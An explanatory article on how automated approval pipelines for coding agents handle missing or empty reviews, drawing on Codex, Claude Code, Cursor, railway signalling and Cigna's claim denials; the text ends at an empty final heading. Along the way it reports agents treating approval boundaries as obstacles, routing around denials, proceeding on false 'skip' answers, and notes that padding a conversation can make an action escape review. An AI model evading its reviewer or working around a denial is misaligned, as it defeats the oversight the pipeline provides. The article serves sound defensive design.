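# Treating an Absent or Empty Review as a Rejection: Fail-Safe Defaults in Automated Approval Pipelines

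## How approval pipelines work and how a review can fail

An approval pipeline is a process in which a proposed change, command or request takes effect only after one or more reviews. The proposed item is called the submission, and a reviewer's explicit approval or rejection of it is the verdict. Software teams have long used such pipelines for code. A programmer opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits, and a colleague reads it before the edits enter the shared codebase. The same process now applies to single commands in coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code and run commands on someone's computer.

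A pipeline's rules usually cover approval and rejection, but they often don't cover a reviewer that crashes, answers too late, or passes a submission without looking at it. The pipeline still has to accept or block the submission. Security engineers have tended to treat a missing review as a rejection since at least 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated their principle of fail-safe defaults. The obvious objection is that most submissions are harmless and that blocking them wastes time and work.

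### One command, from request to effect

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because OpenAI has documented each step. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can change or reach. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default for a code repository, which lets the agent edit most files in the project and read widely elsewhere on the machine but gives it no network access. Even an ordinary task runs into the network restriction if the agent needs to download a library.

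The agent then requests approval to run the download command outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how one line of configuration determines whether the request goes to the user or to a second agent, whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. The reviewing agent receives a shortened transcript of the session and the exact request, but not the working agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. It returns a decision and a rationale. If it approves the request, the command runs. If it denies the request, Codex passes the rationale back to the working agent and instructs it to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user, and never to reach the same result through a workaround.

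Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a second agent is used because OpenAI optimises the working agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. In their illustrative snapshot of the system's use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These ratios depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox settings, so they shouldn't serve as a norm for other deployments.

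Nobody reviewed the 9,280 sandboxed actions because the pipeline relies on the sandbox to contain the damage and doesn't require a review for them. That protection has limits. In OpenAI's own example, an agent plants malicious code in a locally installed package, and the user's editor later runs it outside the sandbox. A missing review is a failure only where the pipeline requires one, which in the snapshot means among the other 720 actions.

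Pull requests pass through the same kind of process at a slower pace. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, distinguishes the code an agent produces from the actions it takes, whose effects may never show up in the code. A developer may have to review both within one task. An agent waiting for approval to run a command is idle until the answer comes, but a pull request can sit in a queue for an afternoon without anyone thinking the process has broken. Silence therefore counts as an absent review only after a deadline, which someone has to set.

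### People, models and test suites

The reviewer in such a pipeline can be a person, a model or a test suite, which is a program that runs the code and checks the results against fixed expectations. Large pipelines combine them. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, summarises how Anthropic reviews changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. Automated tests and builds must pass. Several Claude agents look for bugs, and a separate automated review looks for security problems. A classifier model then assigns each change a level of risk. A low-risk change that has passed the automated checks generally needs no human approval, a medium-risk change needs approval from one person, and a high-risk change needs approval from two.

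Much of the shift towards model reviewers is due to volume. The number of changes entering Anthropic's main code repository each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT, and people cannot realistically read that much code line by line. Delay was already a problem at lower volumes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review across the company's internal projects was often hours. Cloudflare now sends each change first to a group of up to seven specialised model reviewers under a coordinating agent, and the system can approve clean code and block a merge. OpenAI also has a model review every internal pull request. Model reviewers have gained authority as their workload has grown. When Anthropic announced its review product in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, approval was still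 reserved for a person.

A second reason, for single commands, is that people review long streams of prompts poorly. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same post describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the model reviewer built into Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

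This evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the product, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. A developer guarding her own files would probably do better than 13.6%, though it seems unlikely that she would close the whole gap. Anthropic acted on the result by making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Its current documentation lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with some exceptions such as organisations under its HIPAA configuration.

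Handing reviews to models also changes how reviews fail. People can tell when a colleague is on holiday, but a model review typically involves a request to a remote service, repeated many times a day. Some of those requests will time out or return garbled responses with nobody watching.

### What a reviewer can return

A pipeline that sends a submission out for review can get back a considered approval, a considered rejection, nothing usable, or a verdict made without inspecting the submission.

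A reviewer can examine a submission and still reach the wrong verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through, which is only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent. Preventing these errors requires better judgement, since a rule about missing reviews would not catch them.

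A review is absent when no usable verdict arrives by the deadline. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges* warned that some users might not receive automated reviews on their pull requests, and traced the failures to a disruption at GitHub, which hosts those requests. The outage was not evidence about the quality of the waiting changes. A response can also arrive without a usable verdict. Anthropic lists responses that end before the review results arrive, and results that Claude Code cannot read, sometimes because a proxy has rewritten them.

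An empty review is harder to spot than an absent one because a verdict arrives on time and in the right format, even though the reviewer did not examine what it had to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, gives an example in which a prompt shows the command `python3 setup.py` and the user clicks to allow it. The command will run the contents of the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Even a user who reads the whole prompt has not inspected the code she is approving, so an empty review need not come from laziness. Test suites can also produce empty reviews, when a job finds no tests to run and still ends in success.

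An absent review leaves a gap in the record that someone can look for, but an empty approval leaves the same record as a considered one. A high approval rate doesn't reveal empty approvals either, because when nearly every request is harmless, a careful reviewer and one who never looks will both approve nearly everything. The approval rate among Claude Code's users was 97%, and Anthropic suggests that much of this was reflexive clicking. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the requests in the snapshot. The two products put different requests up for review, so the figures can't be used to rank the reviewers. Anthropic's experiment made it possible to distinguish careful reviewers from those who never look because it planted a command that deserved refusal.

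### Four outcomes, two branches

The last step of a pipeline either runs a submitted command or blocks it, and a programmer might write that step as a simple condition. Two natural versions sound almost interchangeable in English. The first blocks the submission if the verdict is "reject" and otherwise runs it. The second runs the submission if the verdict is "approve" and otherwise blocks it.

| What came back | Run unless rejected | Block unless approved |
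|---|---|---|
| Considered approval | Runs | Runs |
| Considered rejection | Blocked | Blocked |
| Nothing usable | Runs | Blocked |
| Approval without inspection | Runs | Runs |

The versions differ only when nothing usable came back. Each treats that case as either an approval or a rejection, though the programmer may never have thought about it. A pipeline's default is the outcome it applies when it has no valid verdict, and every pipeline has one. A pipeline can add a third branch that waits, retries or passes the submission to another reviewer (escalation). The submission stays blocked in the meantime, but if no answer ever comes, the pipeline still either keeps blocking it or lets it through.

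Ordinary testing tends to miss the difference. The first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer, "yes" to block an action and "no" to allow it. Imagine a program around such a filter that checks for "yes" and lets everything else run. It would behave correctly in every test in which the filter answers. On the day the filter returned a blank, the command would run. A program that checked for "no" and blocked everything else would pass the same tests and stop the same command. (Claude Code itself blocks the action when it cannot parse the answer.)

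A failed review is easier to mistake for a clean one when the reviewer reports only the problems it finds. Clean code produces an empty list, and so does a reviewer that crashed before it started, if the surrounding program turns "no output" into "no findings". A pipeline that blocks a merge while any finding remains open will then allow the merge, unless it separately requires proof that the review finished.

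Engineers sometimes choose how a system handles failure, and they may choose differently for different parts of it. If Cloudflare's reviewer fails to fetch a template during setup, the review continues without it, so the reviewer may be working with less than its designers intended. If it fails to connect to the system that holds the code, the job stops. The change then has no review, and what happens to it depends on the rule for merging.

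Approval without inspection, in the bottom row of the table, runs under both versions because both check for the word "approve" and neither checks how the reviewer reached that verdict. A stricter default stops empty reviews only if the pipeline also checks for evidence of inspection and treats a review without it as having no valid verdict.

Engineers say a pipeline "fails open" if it lets a submission through when the review fails, and "fails closed" if it blocks the submission. For example, if the reviewer times out, an agent's command still runs in a pipeline that fails open, but not in one that fails closed.

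A false approval lets through a submission that the pipeline should have stopped, as when a user asks an agent to tidy up old branches and the reviewer lets it delete shared copies that the user meant to keep. A false rejection stops a submission that should have gone through, as when the reviewer blocks the download of a library that the project already lists as a requirement. Anthropic calls false approvals "false negatives" and false rejections "false positives", because its classifier looks for danger. In its measurements, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. Adding a slower second review of the actions the filter flagged cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous ones missed to 17%.

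Those errors come from reviews that took place. The default for missing reviews adds others, and the OpenAI snapshot gives a rough sense of how many. If one review in a hundred had gone missing, a rate invented for illustration, about seven of the 720 would have been lost. A pipeline that failed open would have run those seven commands unreviewed, as many as the reviewer denied in the whole sample. One that failed closed would have blocked them, roughly doubling the number of blocked commands from 7 to 14. These are not counts of mistakes, because running a harmless command without review is not a false approval, and blocking a destructive one is not a false rejection.

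## Fail-safe defaults, and how to tell which side is safe

The rule "block unless approved" comes from early work on computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing mechanisms that control who can read or change stored data. One was fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." This means nobody can open a file unless a rule gives them permission. The alternative is to allow everyone access except those a rule excludes. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

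Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for denying access by default. First, nobody will think carefully about every file in a large system, and a file that nobody thought about is safer shut than open. Second, a mistaken refusal is "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected", whereas a mistaken grant may go unnoticed. Suppose an administrator protects a payroll file with a list of permitted users and forgets to add a clerk. The clerk can't open the file, complains, and gets access within hours. If the administrator instead keeps a list of excluded users and forgets to add a contractor, the contractor can open the file, and the mistake won't surface in ordinary work, which doesn't include checking whether contractors can read the payroll.

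They were writing about standing rules, which an administrator sets once and a computer applies many times. A review is a fresh judgement about one submission, but most of the reasoning still applies. A developer whose change is stuck will ask why, while a change that went through without a review looks much like any other. The reasoning is weaker when the pipeline refuses a coding agent, which may take another route without asking the user, as Codex sometimes did. If a crashed reviewer caused the refusals, the crash could then go unnoticed for quite a while.

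Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings", so a design that breaks one needs a careful look but may be fine. They counted preventing an authorised person from using a system as a security violation, alongside leaking data and altering it. In a pipeline that fails closed, anyone who can crash the reviewer can commit that violation against everyone whose work is waiting.

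### Doors, trains and aircraft

The term "fail-safe" is confusing because lock makers use it for the opposite behaviour. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), a guide to electric door hardware, defines a fail-safe lock as one that unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock as one that stays locked. A fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense refuses access instead. The meanings differ because the lock is designed to keep people from dying in a burning building they can't get out of, while the default is designed to keep them from stealing what is in a file they shouldn't be able to open.

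Fail-safe is best understood to mean that when a system fails, it ends up in a state that protects people or property. Fail-closed means only that the system blocks when it fails, which may or may not protect them. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a fault, usually because it has a spare for whatever broke.

Builders mostly avoid choosing between trapping people and admitting intruders by treating entry and exit separately. Most electric locks control only entry, and people inside can leave whether or not the power is on. Fail-secure locks are much more common on these doors, according to iDigHardware, since a fail-safe lock on an outside door would let anyone in during a power cut. A lock that can also keep people in, such as an electromagnetic lock, has to let them out when the power fails. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with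 a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. A pipeline could likewise have one default for adding changes and another for removing them.

On railways, blocking is nearly always the protective state. If the cable to an old semaphore signal breaks, gravity returns the arm to the stop position. Network Rail's *Signals and points failure* describes the modern equivalent in Britain. Signals turn red when the system detects a problem, and if a power cut leaves a signal dark, drivers know not to pass it without a green or yellow light. A dark signal is like an absent review, and the driver's rule is to stop unless she sees permission. Train detection works on the same basis. Current runs through the rails to a relay, and the system treats a section of track as empty only while current reaches the relay. A train on the section diverts the current,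 and a failed circuit normally has the same effect, according to Network Rail's *Track circuits explained*.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Strategic Risk Chapters* (2025), from Britain's rail regulator, describe stopping every train as "safe in the short term", but the delays lead railway companies to switch to "degraded" working, a set of procedures for moving trains while the equipment is out of order. These procedures have few engineering controls and depend on staff following the process and communicating well, so the regulator considers them less reliable and wants companies to avoid them as far as possible. It also warns of "reset and go", in which a driver resets the train protection equipment and continues without the signaller's authority. The risks of failing closed therefore include whatever people do to get moving again, and an engineer might switch off a broken reviewer to clear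 the queue, much as that driver resets the equipment and carries on.

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so its designers often aim for fail-operational systems. One arrangement runs three identical units, compares their outputs, and carries on after one unit fails. If a second fails, the system detects the fault and turns itself off. Railways also use some fail-operational equipment, such as backup power supplies that take over when the main supply fails. A pipeline with a standby reviewer is fail-operational until the standby also fails, and then its default applies.

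### Four tests for the safe side

Finding the safe side means comparing the harm from a false approval with the harm from a false rejection. A later section does this by calculating expected loss. Four rougher tests need no probabilities and are often enough to decide.

One test of which default is safer is whether people can undo its errors. A wrongly blocked submission can usually go through later, whereas a wrongly approved one might delete a database that has no backup or reveal a confidential document to a stranger. This tends to favour blocking, but some rejections can't be undone either, such as one that makes a bid miss its deadline.

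Who is harmed by an error also matters. A team that releases an unreviewed change avoids a delay and passes the risk to its users. People who set a default will probably tolerate too many errors of a kind that doesn't harm them, so their opinion about which side is safe deserves less weight.

The safe default also depends on whether waiting is harmful. A stopped train can stay stopped for a while without much danger, but an aircraft can't safely stop in midair. If damage grows by the minute, holding a submission means accepting that damage, even though nobody has formally decided anything.

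The last test, which error gets noticed, comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's own argument. Railways provide some evidence for it. A "wrong-side" failure is a signalling fault that leaves trains free to move towards danger, and the Office of Rail and Road thinks that some of these may go unnoticed. At many signal boxes, a signaller will notice that a track circuit has failed to detect a train only if they look at the right part of a display at the right time. A signal that is red when it should be green gets noticed because it holds up a train.

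A pipeline could instead approve on silence, log the event, and rely on the log to reveal any harm. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a similar approach, in which a reliable record of a leak may be nearly as good as preventing it. For example, an army that knows its plan has leaked can write a new one. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach, because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover a breach, and a clever attacker can erase the traces. Wrong refusals can also go unnoticed, since the person refused has to know that the refusal was wrong and have a practical way to complain.

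### A deployment and a rollback

Blocking is the safer default by all four tests when a reviewer times out during a routine production deployment, in which a team replaces the version of a service that customers are using with a newer one. If the team holds the release, it can send it out that afternoon, and the delay mostly affects the team itself. If the team lets the release through and it contains a serious bug, the customers bear the damage, some of which, such as overwritten records, may be permanent. The people waiting for a blocked release know about it immediately, but a subtle bug may take weeks to show.

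Volume weakens this conclusion somewhat. At Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day, a one-hour reviewer outage would hold up about 1,250 of them if they arrived evenly. Some releases are also urgent. If attackers are already using a security hole, it stays open while the fix waits for review.

The safe side is harder to identify for an urgent rollback. Suppose a service goes down five minutes after a new version is released. The engineers want to roll back to the previous version, but the pipeline requires a review for that too, and the reviewer doesn't answer, perhaps because the same outage took it down. Each minute of waiting harms customers, and that harm can't be undone. The engineers can usually reverse a rollback by reinstalling the newer version, and because the whole team is watching, they would notice if the rollback made things worse. Approving therefore seems to be the safe side. The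 main exception is a release that changed the format of stored data, because the old version might then misread or damage the records.

The permission has to be narrow, since anyone in a hurry can call a submission urgent. A workable rule would let a rollback through without a fresh review only if it restores the exact version that ran before, that version passed its own review, and the data format hasn't changed. A simple program can check these conditions while the reviewer is down. The rule still counts as permission rather than exclusion, because the engineers wrote it before the emergency and everything outside it stays blocked. It also fits another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should check every access for authority, during recovery as well as in normal operation.

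### An insurer that rejected claims in bulk

Rejection can also be the more harmful error. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Under a system called PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a computer checked claims against a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna accepted them, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees, one of whom said that fifty took about ten seconds. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

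Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody lost care as a result because the reviews took place after treatment.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

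The figures show how quickly the doctors signed, but not how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna in which Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited an overturn rate of about 80% for certain denials of requests made before treatment. Those were a different kind of denial, and the PXDX rate could be much lower.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Law, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three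 plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed in August, left two named plaintiffs and no trial date. On 30 October they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

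Before PXDX, Cigna had often approved such claims by default. Alan Muney, who developed the system, told ProPublica that paying small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. In a 2014 presentation, Cigna described its practice for one nerve test as "Pay for all conditions without review" and estimated that adding the test to the list would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna went from approving these claims uninspected to rejecting some of them uninspected. Muney argued that everyone benefits when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care, and paying every claim unread does have a cost, which other customers may end up bearing.

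The four tests still count against the bulk denials. Cigna set the default, and it kept the money when a denial was wrong. A patient could reverse the error, but in van Terheyden's case this took most of a year and much persistence. Waiting did less harm than it does in an outage, so Cigna's defence has some merit on this point.

Whether anyone notices the error seems to me the wrong thing for an insurer to take for granted here.

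Every patient receives a letter, but few can judge whether the medical reasoning behind it is sound. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial, and former employees said that many pay the bill. PBS's Ali Rogin reported that insurers across the industry issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. The payroll clerk complains because she knows she is entitled to the file. When people do not know what they are entitled to, a mistaken refusal can go unnoticed for as long as a mistaken grant.

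Saltzer and Schroeder's principle leads to the same answer as the tests because the submission in Cigna's pipeline was the denial. The computer proposed a denial and a doctor's signature put it into effect, so signing fifty of them in ten seconds was a run of empty approvals. Had the pipeline failed closed, Cigna would have issued no denial until a doctor had opened the file. Until then, it would have had to keep the claim pending or pay it, much as some laws treat an authority's silence as consent. A blocked denial looks like an approved claim to the patient, so "reject" can mean opposite things depending on how the submission is worded, while the harm to the patient stays the same. Rejecting is the safe side only where the four tests favour it for the submission in question.

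## When no verdict arrives

A pipeline applies its default only once it counts a review as missing. This is easy to establish when the reviewer returns an error, but a reviewer that has returned nothing may still be working. The reason no verdict arrived also matters afterwards, because an agent should respond differently to "denied" than to "nobody checked this".

### How a verdict goes missing

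A reviewer may be too slow, crash, fail to start, or lose its connection. Its answer may be cut off or in a form the program can't parse, and a submission may be too long for the reviewing model to read. A human reviewer may close the terminal window while an approval prompt is open. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) made Codex treat a closed terminal as a shutdown, which cancels any pending approval along with the rest of the work.

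Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code gives a fairly full list of ways in which a model reviewer can fail to produce a decision, and the remedies differ a lot:

| Why there is no verdict | What fixes it |
|---|---|
| The reviewing model is overloaded, rate-limited or timing out | Trying again after a few seconds, if the fault is temporary |
| The reviewer's answer is unreadable | Trying again, which usually works |
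| The user's login has expired | Claude Code renews the login and retries once |
| The user's Amazon cloud account has no access to the reviewing model | Someone has to grant access |
| The conversation is too long for the reviewer | Shortening the conversation |
| A separate safety filter refuses the review request because of earlier text in the conversation | Starting a new conversation, or having the user approve the action |

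Some of these faults affect one request, and others affect every request until somebody intervenes. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login made every review fail, so auto mode blocked every action that needed checking until the login was renewed. Someone watching could easily have mistaken this for a very strict reviewer.

The last two rows also suggest that reviews go missing more often in long sessions and in sessions containing text that trips a filter. Actions that go unreviewed for these reasons are probably somewhat riskier than average. Someone who wanted an action to escape review might cause the failure on purpose, for example by padding the conversation until it is too long to review.

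### A slow reviewer and a dead one

Suppose one reviewer needs 25 seconds to check a long command, and another crashed after two seconds without sending an error. After 20 seconds, the program waiting for them has received nothing from either. If every review finished within 30 seconds, the program could tell them apart by waiting that long, but a model service under heavy load has no guaranteed maximum response time.

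Claude Code's handling of slow responses shows how awkward this is. When it has received no data for 20 seconds, it displays a banner with a countdown to the moment when it will abandon the connection. Anthropic explains that the request "hasn't failed yet" at this point. Some companies route their traffic through a gateway, an intermediate server that may hold back a response until it is complete, so a perfectly healthy response can look like minutes of silence. Claude Code therefore usually gives its second attempt just under ten minutes to start receiving an answer. For the first attempt, it adds a second to the wait for every 32 kilobytes in the request. (These settings cover its requests to models generally, and aren't specific to reviews.)

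A reviewer could send regular signals to show that it is still running. These help detect crashes, but the server may keep sending them while the review itself is stuck. Ignoring the signals can lead the pipeline to abandon a review that is still in progress. Until version 2.1.222, for example, Claude Code counted only pieces of the response as activity, so it could abandon some responses that came through gateways while the server's signals were still arriving.

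A passed deadline is weak evidence about the reviewer and almost no evidence about the submission, because the deadline mainly reflects how long an engineer thought it was worth waiting.

### Choosing a deadline

Suppose a pipeline sends out 10,000 reviews a day, of which 99% finish within 20 seconds and 99.9% within 60 seconds. A 20-second deadline leaves 100 reviews a day without a verdict, while a 60-second deadline leaves 10.

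Another option is to keep the 20-second deadline and retry once. If the two attempts are independent, so that a slow first attempt doesn't make a slow second one more likely, the chance that both miss the deadline is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. About one review a day would go missing and nobody would wait more than 40 seconds, both of which are better than with the 60-second deadline.

The benefit of the retry depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. Suppose 50 of the 100 slow reviews are of long submissions and would take more than 20 seconds on every attempt. The retry then recovers nearly all of the other 50, whose delays are random, but none of these, so about 50 reviews a day still go missing. The 60-second deadline would do better here because it gives the long reviews more time to finish.

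Retries don't help much in an outage. If the reviewer is down for an hour and submissions arrive evenly, about 417 are affected. Both attempts fail for nearly all of them, and the retries double the number of requests to a service that is already failing. In normal operation, at one missing review a day, the pipeline would take more than a year to accumulate that many. A pipeline with sensible retries will therefore probably see most of its missing verdicts in clumps, and its default will matter most when the reviewer is completely unavailable.

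In the OpenAI snapshot from earlier, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, or just under 1%. If it would have denied missing reviews at roughly the same rate, a pipeline that failed open at 20 seconds would run about one command a day that the reviewer would have denied. With a 60-second deadline it would run one every ten days, and with an independent retry about one every hundred days. The one-hour outage would add about four more such commands. Failing closed would prevent all of these, but at 20 seconds it would also hold up about 99 commands a day that the reviewer would have approved.

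Deadlines for people are harder to set because the time they need varies more. On the forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user who requested a longer timeout described getting up to ten questions at once, some of which took thought and manual investigation (*Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*). A time limit suited to approving a familiar command would expire before this user had finished answering.

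### How Cursor's agent heard "skip" when nobody had answered

Cursor's agent can show the user a dialog with several questions and wait for the user to answer them or press a button to skip them. DevinBaillie's *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (2026), a bug report on Cursor's forum, described cases in which the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", although the user had done nothing.

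DevinBaillie tested this by opening eight dialogs over about 15 hours, with two runs of four kinds of dialog, and submitting no answers. All eight ended in the same false skip, after these delays:

| Questions in the dialog | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Four, single choice | 2 h 35 min 29 s | 1 h 39 min 9 s |
| Two, single choice | 18 min 28 s | 2 h 19 min 49 s |
| One, with long text | 20 min 30 s | 2 h 19 min 6 s |
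| Four, multiple choice | 3 h 17 min 24 s | 2 h 3 min 24 s |

The delays rule out a fixed-length timer. The type of dialog doesn't seem to explain them either, since the two-question dialog lasted more than seven times as long in the second run as in the first. DevinBaillie was using the computer when two of the skips happened, so it wasn't always idle. In a separate overnight session, a skip arrived after about 44 seconds. At least once, the agent received a skip while the user was still typing the answers.

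A Cursor developer confirmed the bug and explained its cause. The editor waits for an answer over a network connection, which can close if nothing passes over it for a while. The code that asks a user to review a command or an edit detects when the connection closes, but the code that asks questions did not. When the connection dropped, the pending question returned an empty result, which Cursor turned into the message that the user had skipped the question.

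Code that turns "no answers" into "skipped" would be enough to make Cursor treat a lost connection as consent, even if nobody there decided that it should. Such code is reasonable if the skip button is the only way to produce no answers. The agent could not detect the mistake, because the false message was identical to the real one. Another user in the same thread reported that the agent had repeatedly announced a skip, gone ahead with defaults and finished changing files while the questions were still on the screen.

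DevinBaillie pointed out that skipping a question is dangerous when it concerns deleting files or changing a database. The workaround was a standing instruction to the agent to ignore skip messages, repeat the question as ordinary text and end its turn. A Cursor developer called this sensible, but the company warned in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions* that a custom rule could not reliably prevent the problem because the editor could lose the waiting state.

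Cursor's staff also gave differing accounts of whether the behaviour was intended. The same reply called it a bug for the agent to continue while a question is open. In the thread about longer timeouts, a staff member described continuing after a timeout as the best default for most users, but conceded that the agent couldn't tell a timeout from a skip. The software may have had both a deliberate timer and a bug, or one employee may have been justifying after the fact what the other had identified as a bug.

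The developers say that from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting and the question stays open if the connection drops. DevinBaillie had suggested a separate message for timeouts, but Cursor decided against it, reasoning that a skip could no longer happen without the user's action. The fix is reasonable for the fault they found, but it assumes that nothing else can produce an empty result. A separate message would have protected users against faults that nobody has found yet.

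### Unanswered questions in Claude Code

Claude Code has a similar question tool, and in mid-2026 the agent also continued when a question went unanswered, in this case by design. Thariq, who maintains the tool at Anthropic, explained on the forum Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs, so he had tried letting the agent continue. One user replied that they had left an hours-long project running and come back to find it stuck on a question from near the start.

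People at Anthropic had liked the change, but many users objected, partly because the company hadn't listed it in the changelog. Thariq apologised, wrote that the release "did not meet our bar", and agreed that users should have had to opt in. Version 2.1.200, released in early July, made the dialogs wait by default (Anthropic). Users can still set them to continue after 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

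Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) notes that in that case the dialog submits whichever option the user has selected, even if another is labeled "Recommended". If the user hasn't selected anything, it submits no selection. So a user who selects "drop the old tables", has second thoughts and goes to ask a colleague may return to find that the agent has taken the selection as an answer, although submitting no selection would have reflected the user's indecision more accurately.

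Thariq also wrote that he had never really meant the question tool to be a safety gate, although some users relied on it as one. Separating questions from permission checks is sound in principle, because a question only collects information, and an agent that guesses the answer may still need approval for the command that follows. But agents also use the question tool to ask things like "Shall I delete these files?", and a user who sees this will reasonably assume that nothing happens until she answers.

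Auto mode makes the distinction harder to maintain. Anthropic says auto mode nudges Claude to continue without asking for clarification, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on Claude asking. The questions Claude still asks are therefore more likely to be checkpoints the user wanted.

A false answer can also mislead a later permission check. Model reviewers judge the user's consent from the session transcript, and they sometimes misjudge it even when the transcript is accurate. If the transcript records a skip the user never made or an option she never submitted, the reviewer may approve a command because of that entry. Nobody in either forum discussion reported this happening, but the question tool does nothing to prevent it.

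A related case arises in Anthropic's Claude Code, which prompts users before charging them for models that cost extra once their normal allowance runs out. When a user was connected remotely, older versions waited 60 seconds for a reply and then continued with the user's default model. This avoided an unauthorised charge, but a different model finished the job. Since version 2.1.236, Claude Code can instead end the turn and report that the prompt went unanswered.

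### Permission checks that get no answer

Claude Code and Codex both handle a missing verdict differently when they are checking permission. If Anthropic's server should review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed", in Anthropic's words. If the server doesn't offer reviews for that session, Claude Code sends the action to its own reviewing model. The distinction is useful because another attempt may be enough to get one missing verdict, but a session without the service needs a different reviewer.

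A developer can run Claude Code from a script, with nobody present to approve its actions. By default, such a run starts in a mode that requires approval for many actions, and it denies them unless the developer has supplied a rule or program to approve them. Because the reviewer's absence is predictable, the run doesn't need a deadline for a response.

The denial messages are more informative than a plain refusal. When a safety filter has blocked the review request, Claude Code explains that the denial isn't a judgement that the action is unsafe, and tells the agent to move on to other tasks. When a conversation is too long to check, the message says that the action "was not reviewed and did not run".

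Codex has treated a missing verdict as a block since the first version of its automatic reviewer, then called the guardian. The pull request that introduced it, OpenAI's *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, says that it fails closed on a timeout, a failure to start, malformed output or any other review error. It had no separate label for timeouts, so when a review ran out of time, the working agent received the same kind of message as when the reviewer had rejected its command under the safety policy.

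OpenAI corrected this in two steps in April 2026. On 10 April, a programmer added "timed out" to the possible review results, with the command still blocked. Users can't select this result when they answer an approval prompt, so only a failed review can produce it. Cursor's skip message lacked this property. On 12 April, a second change gave the working agent separate guidance after a timeout. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

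Developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's tools don't get this reviewer automatically. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells those working on authorised security testing to check each sensitive action before it runs and to fail closed if the review times out or is unavailable.

### Why "blocked" and "rejected" need separate labels

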